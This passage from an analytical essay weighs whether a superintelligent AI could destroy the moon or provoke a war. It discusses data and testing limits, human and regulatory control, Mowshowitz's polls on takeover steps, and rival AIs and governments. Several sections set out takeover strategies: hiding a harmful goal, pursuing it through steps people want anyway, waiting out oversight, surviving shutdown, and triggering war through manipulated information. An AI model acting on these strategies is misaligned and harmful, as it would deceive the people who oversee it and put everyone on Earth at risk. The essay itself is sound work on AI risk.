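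The laws that govern atoms are well known, but the agent could not use them to simulate everything, because exact calculations quickly become impossible as the number of electrons grows. One unit of table salt has 28 electrons, each with three coordinates. With ten possible values for each coordinate, a full quantum description has $10^{84}$ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

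Chemists rarely attempt such calculations, because approximations often give useful answers with far less work. Yudkowsky recalls that in 2008 people doubted even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold. By 2020, a specialised AI system, AlphaFold 2, was doing it well. He sees the argument about experiments as the same mistake. But AlphaFold 2 learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that people had measured over several decades. Its success shows that a clever method can get much more out of existing data than experts expect, but gives less reason to think the method would work where nobody has collected the data.

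The objection is weaker in one respect for a lunar industry made of ordinary steel, glass and silicon. Engineers can often design a new circuit board that works the first time, because they know exactly how each component behaves. They also build new skyscrapers without going through several failed prototypes. A superintelligence might design a good furnace from well-understood parts with very few trials.

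Long tests under lunar conditions would still be necessary. Suppose people would need twenty years to develop the first self-copying plant, ten for thinking and ten for building and testing. An agent that thought instantly would still need ten years. If it also needed only half as many tests, and the building and testing time fell in proportion, it would need five. Better thinking can therefore shorten development a great deal, but more copies of the agent can't eliminate the time the remaining tests take.

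The short route to molecular machines is possible in principle, but it depends on an unproven ability to succeed without new data. The need for data is a weaker objection to the willing route, where people would run the experiments and expect failures. Those experiments would add years, but an agent with a seventy-year plan may have time for them.

### Who controls the machines?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that intelligence alone leads to power. An AI system at large would begin without workers, factories or raw materials. He imagines one with a trillion dollars and a million virtual workers, and asks how it would build an army of robots. A large factory needs permits, so local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would notice what they were building, and some would tell the government. If the system moved to a remote island, it would first have to build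 a port and an airport, and the deliveries would attract attention.

The moon is worse than the island in most of these respects. It has no air, and everything has to arrive on a licensed rocket. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, governments have to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, so an agent couldn't build much there without at least one government's approval.

But Lee's example is persuasive largely because the factory makes a private army, which would alarm officials. Many officials would welcome a lunar mine, and its workers would have nothing suspicious to report. Karnofsky's point about property also applies, since the mine could officially belong to humans. The physical obstacles remain, but the suspicion that Lee relies on might come very late.

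His remedy is to keep AI systems from controlling weapons and important infrastructure. That would protect the moon if people kept to it. But the commercial pressures that lead people to give an agent more output channels would also push them to break the rule, and they would have to keep it for as long as the agent was prepared to wait.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumption that a more capable system automatically becomes a more powerful one, according to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*. They argue that safety depends mainly on institutions, incentives and regulation. On their view, a superintelligence would have only as much power over a launch site as people and their rules allowed.

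*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI may change the world slowly at first and still turn out to be unlike earlier technologies. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that adoption will always be as slow as it is today. But it doesn't show that AI will gain power by becoming more capable, so the disagreement is about what control people will choose to give AI, and how soon.

Slow adoption of AI would protect the moon less than it would protect against a sudden attack. In a project that lasts seventy years or more, the system could wait ten years for companies to trust AI with their purchasing and another ten for mines to run without human operators. But the delay would also give people time to learn how such systems go wrong and to change the rules. Whether they would use that time well is a political question that we can't settle by calculating doubling times.

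### Where people begin to doubt

In 2023 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz ran a series of polls on Twitter to find out which step of an AI takeover people thought would fail. He described a superintelligence that was loose on the internet, could copy itself and wanted to kill everyone. To remove some common objections, he assumed that it could not improve itself or invent anything fundamentally new. Its plan had ten steps, including earning money, hiring people, preventing other superintelligences from existing, gaining power, surviving attempts to shut it down and automating the infrastructure. For each step, voters estimated how likely it was to work if the earlier steps had worked.

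Few voters doubted that it could earn money or hire people. The step about other superintelligences divided them most, with 48.6% expecting failure and 43.7% expecting success. On the plan as a whole, 34.1% favoured the superintelligence and 49.1% did not. About a third still expected humans to survive after it had taken control and automated everything it needed, which suggests some rejected the premise.

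Mowshowitz's readers are not a representative sample, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the public thinks, but the pattern of answers is more informative. Roughly the same 30% of voters doubted each of the last five steps. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how capable a superintelligence would be, and less about the individual steps. Scientific American has published a sceptic's argument that such disasters need a long series of ifs, any one of which could fail. The voters do not seem to have judged the plan this way. If they had treated the ten steps as independent and given each an 80% chance, they would have given the whole plan about 11%.

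The moon question assumes that some of the sceptic's conditions are already met, since it starts with a superintelligence that has its goal. It also adds steps that Mowshowitz's poll left out, such as getting a factory on the moon to make its own chips.

#### Rivals

Other AI systems could make the project much harder by helping governments check a company's designs, notice strange orders or find hidden instructions in the factory's software. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power would not protect us if AI systems shared goals that conflicted with ours and worked together. That seems right, but very few goals involve destroying the moon, so an agent with that aim could not count on others to share it and would have to offer them something in return for their help.

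Some rivals might help the agent by accident. A system that wanted the moon's rock for computing hardware, for example, would also take the moon apart. Others might want to keep it intact as a source of materials for later. Any one superintelligence is therefore less likely to get its way in a world with many of them, although the moon might still be destroyed.

Governments could resist more directly. At 2021 prices, Karnofsky's training run would have cost about 10 trillion dollars, a tenth of the world's yearly output. Even if the price fell sharply by 2036, governments would probably fund such systems or watch them closely. China and the United States might each fear that the other would build one first, and either might sabotage the other's laboratories or factories. A lunar industry would add to that fear, because a machine that can throw rock off the moon is also a weapon. Rock that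 falls from the moon reaches Earth at about 11 kilometres per second, with some fourteen times the energy of the same mass of TNT.

Rivalry could also help the agent. A government racing a rival has a reason to build quickly, to claim territory on the moon and to excuse odd behaviour in a system that gives it an advantage. It might put its best AI systems in guarded sites that have their own power supply and that the agent could later use as the headquarters Karnofsky describes. The effect of resistance therefore depends on whether governments fear the agent more than they fear each other.

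Karnofsky expects warning signs, but compares them to those before a civil war, which often fail to prevent it. Mowshowitz doubts that people would agree to shut such a system down, because many would be profiting from it. Opponents of the moon project would at least have decades of visible construction as evidence.

### Would a harmful goal be harder?

Destroying the moon could easily be a disaster for everyone on Earth. If one millionth of the moon's mass fell here at 11 kilometres per second, it would release about $4\times10^{24}$ joules, roughly ten times as much as the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Even if no debris reached Earth, people would be left with only the Sun's weaker tides and a night sky without a moon. Once people understood this, very few would support the agent and a great many would oppose it.

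People who already want a goal have their own reasons to continue when the agent makes mistakes, and they may defend it against critics. If the goal is harmful, the agent has to hide it or reach it through steps that people want anyway.

The agent could use the second approach on the moon project for a surprisingly long time. The harm would be far in the future, perhaps after everyone who approved the first factory had died, and people have often been slow to give up present benefits to prevent distant harm. But the goal would eventually require something nobody wanted, and by then the agent would need either people who had stopped paying attention or machines it could run without human consent.

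Provoking a war would be much easier, because it is a triggered goal and some people may already want one. On 13 July 1870 the Prussian statesman Otto von Bismarck shortened a telegram about a meeting between his king and the French ambassador to a few sentences, making it seem that each had insulted the other. He gave it to the press, and France declared war six days later. The telegram probably had this effect only because Bismarck led a government with a large army and politicians on both sides were ready to fight.

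Even a triggered goal can fail at a single layer. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An agent that wanted a nuclear war would have to get past people like him, but it would not have to teach anyone to build a missile. If nobody traced the attempt, it could also try again in the next crisis.

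| | Provoking a war | Destroying the moon |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Armies and weapons exist | Nearly all of it has to be built |
| Supporters | Some leaders may already want to fight | Many for the early steps, almost none for the last |
| Time | Days to years | Probably seventy years or more |
| Chance to intervene | A few people, sometimes with only minutes | Many people, over decades |
| After a failed attempt | The weapons are still there | Money, machines and trust may be gone |

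The two goals also conflict. A major war could destroy the launch sites, chip factories and power stations that a lunar industry would need for its first decades. Until its machines could operate without people, an agent that wanted to destroy the moon would have a strong reason to prevent war on Earth.
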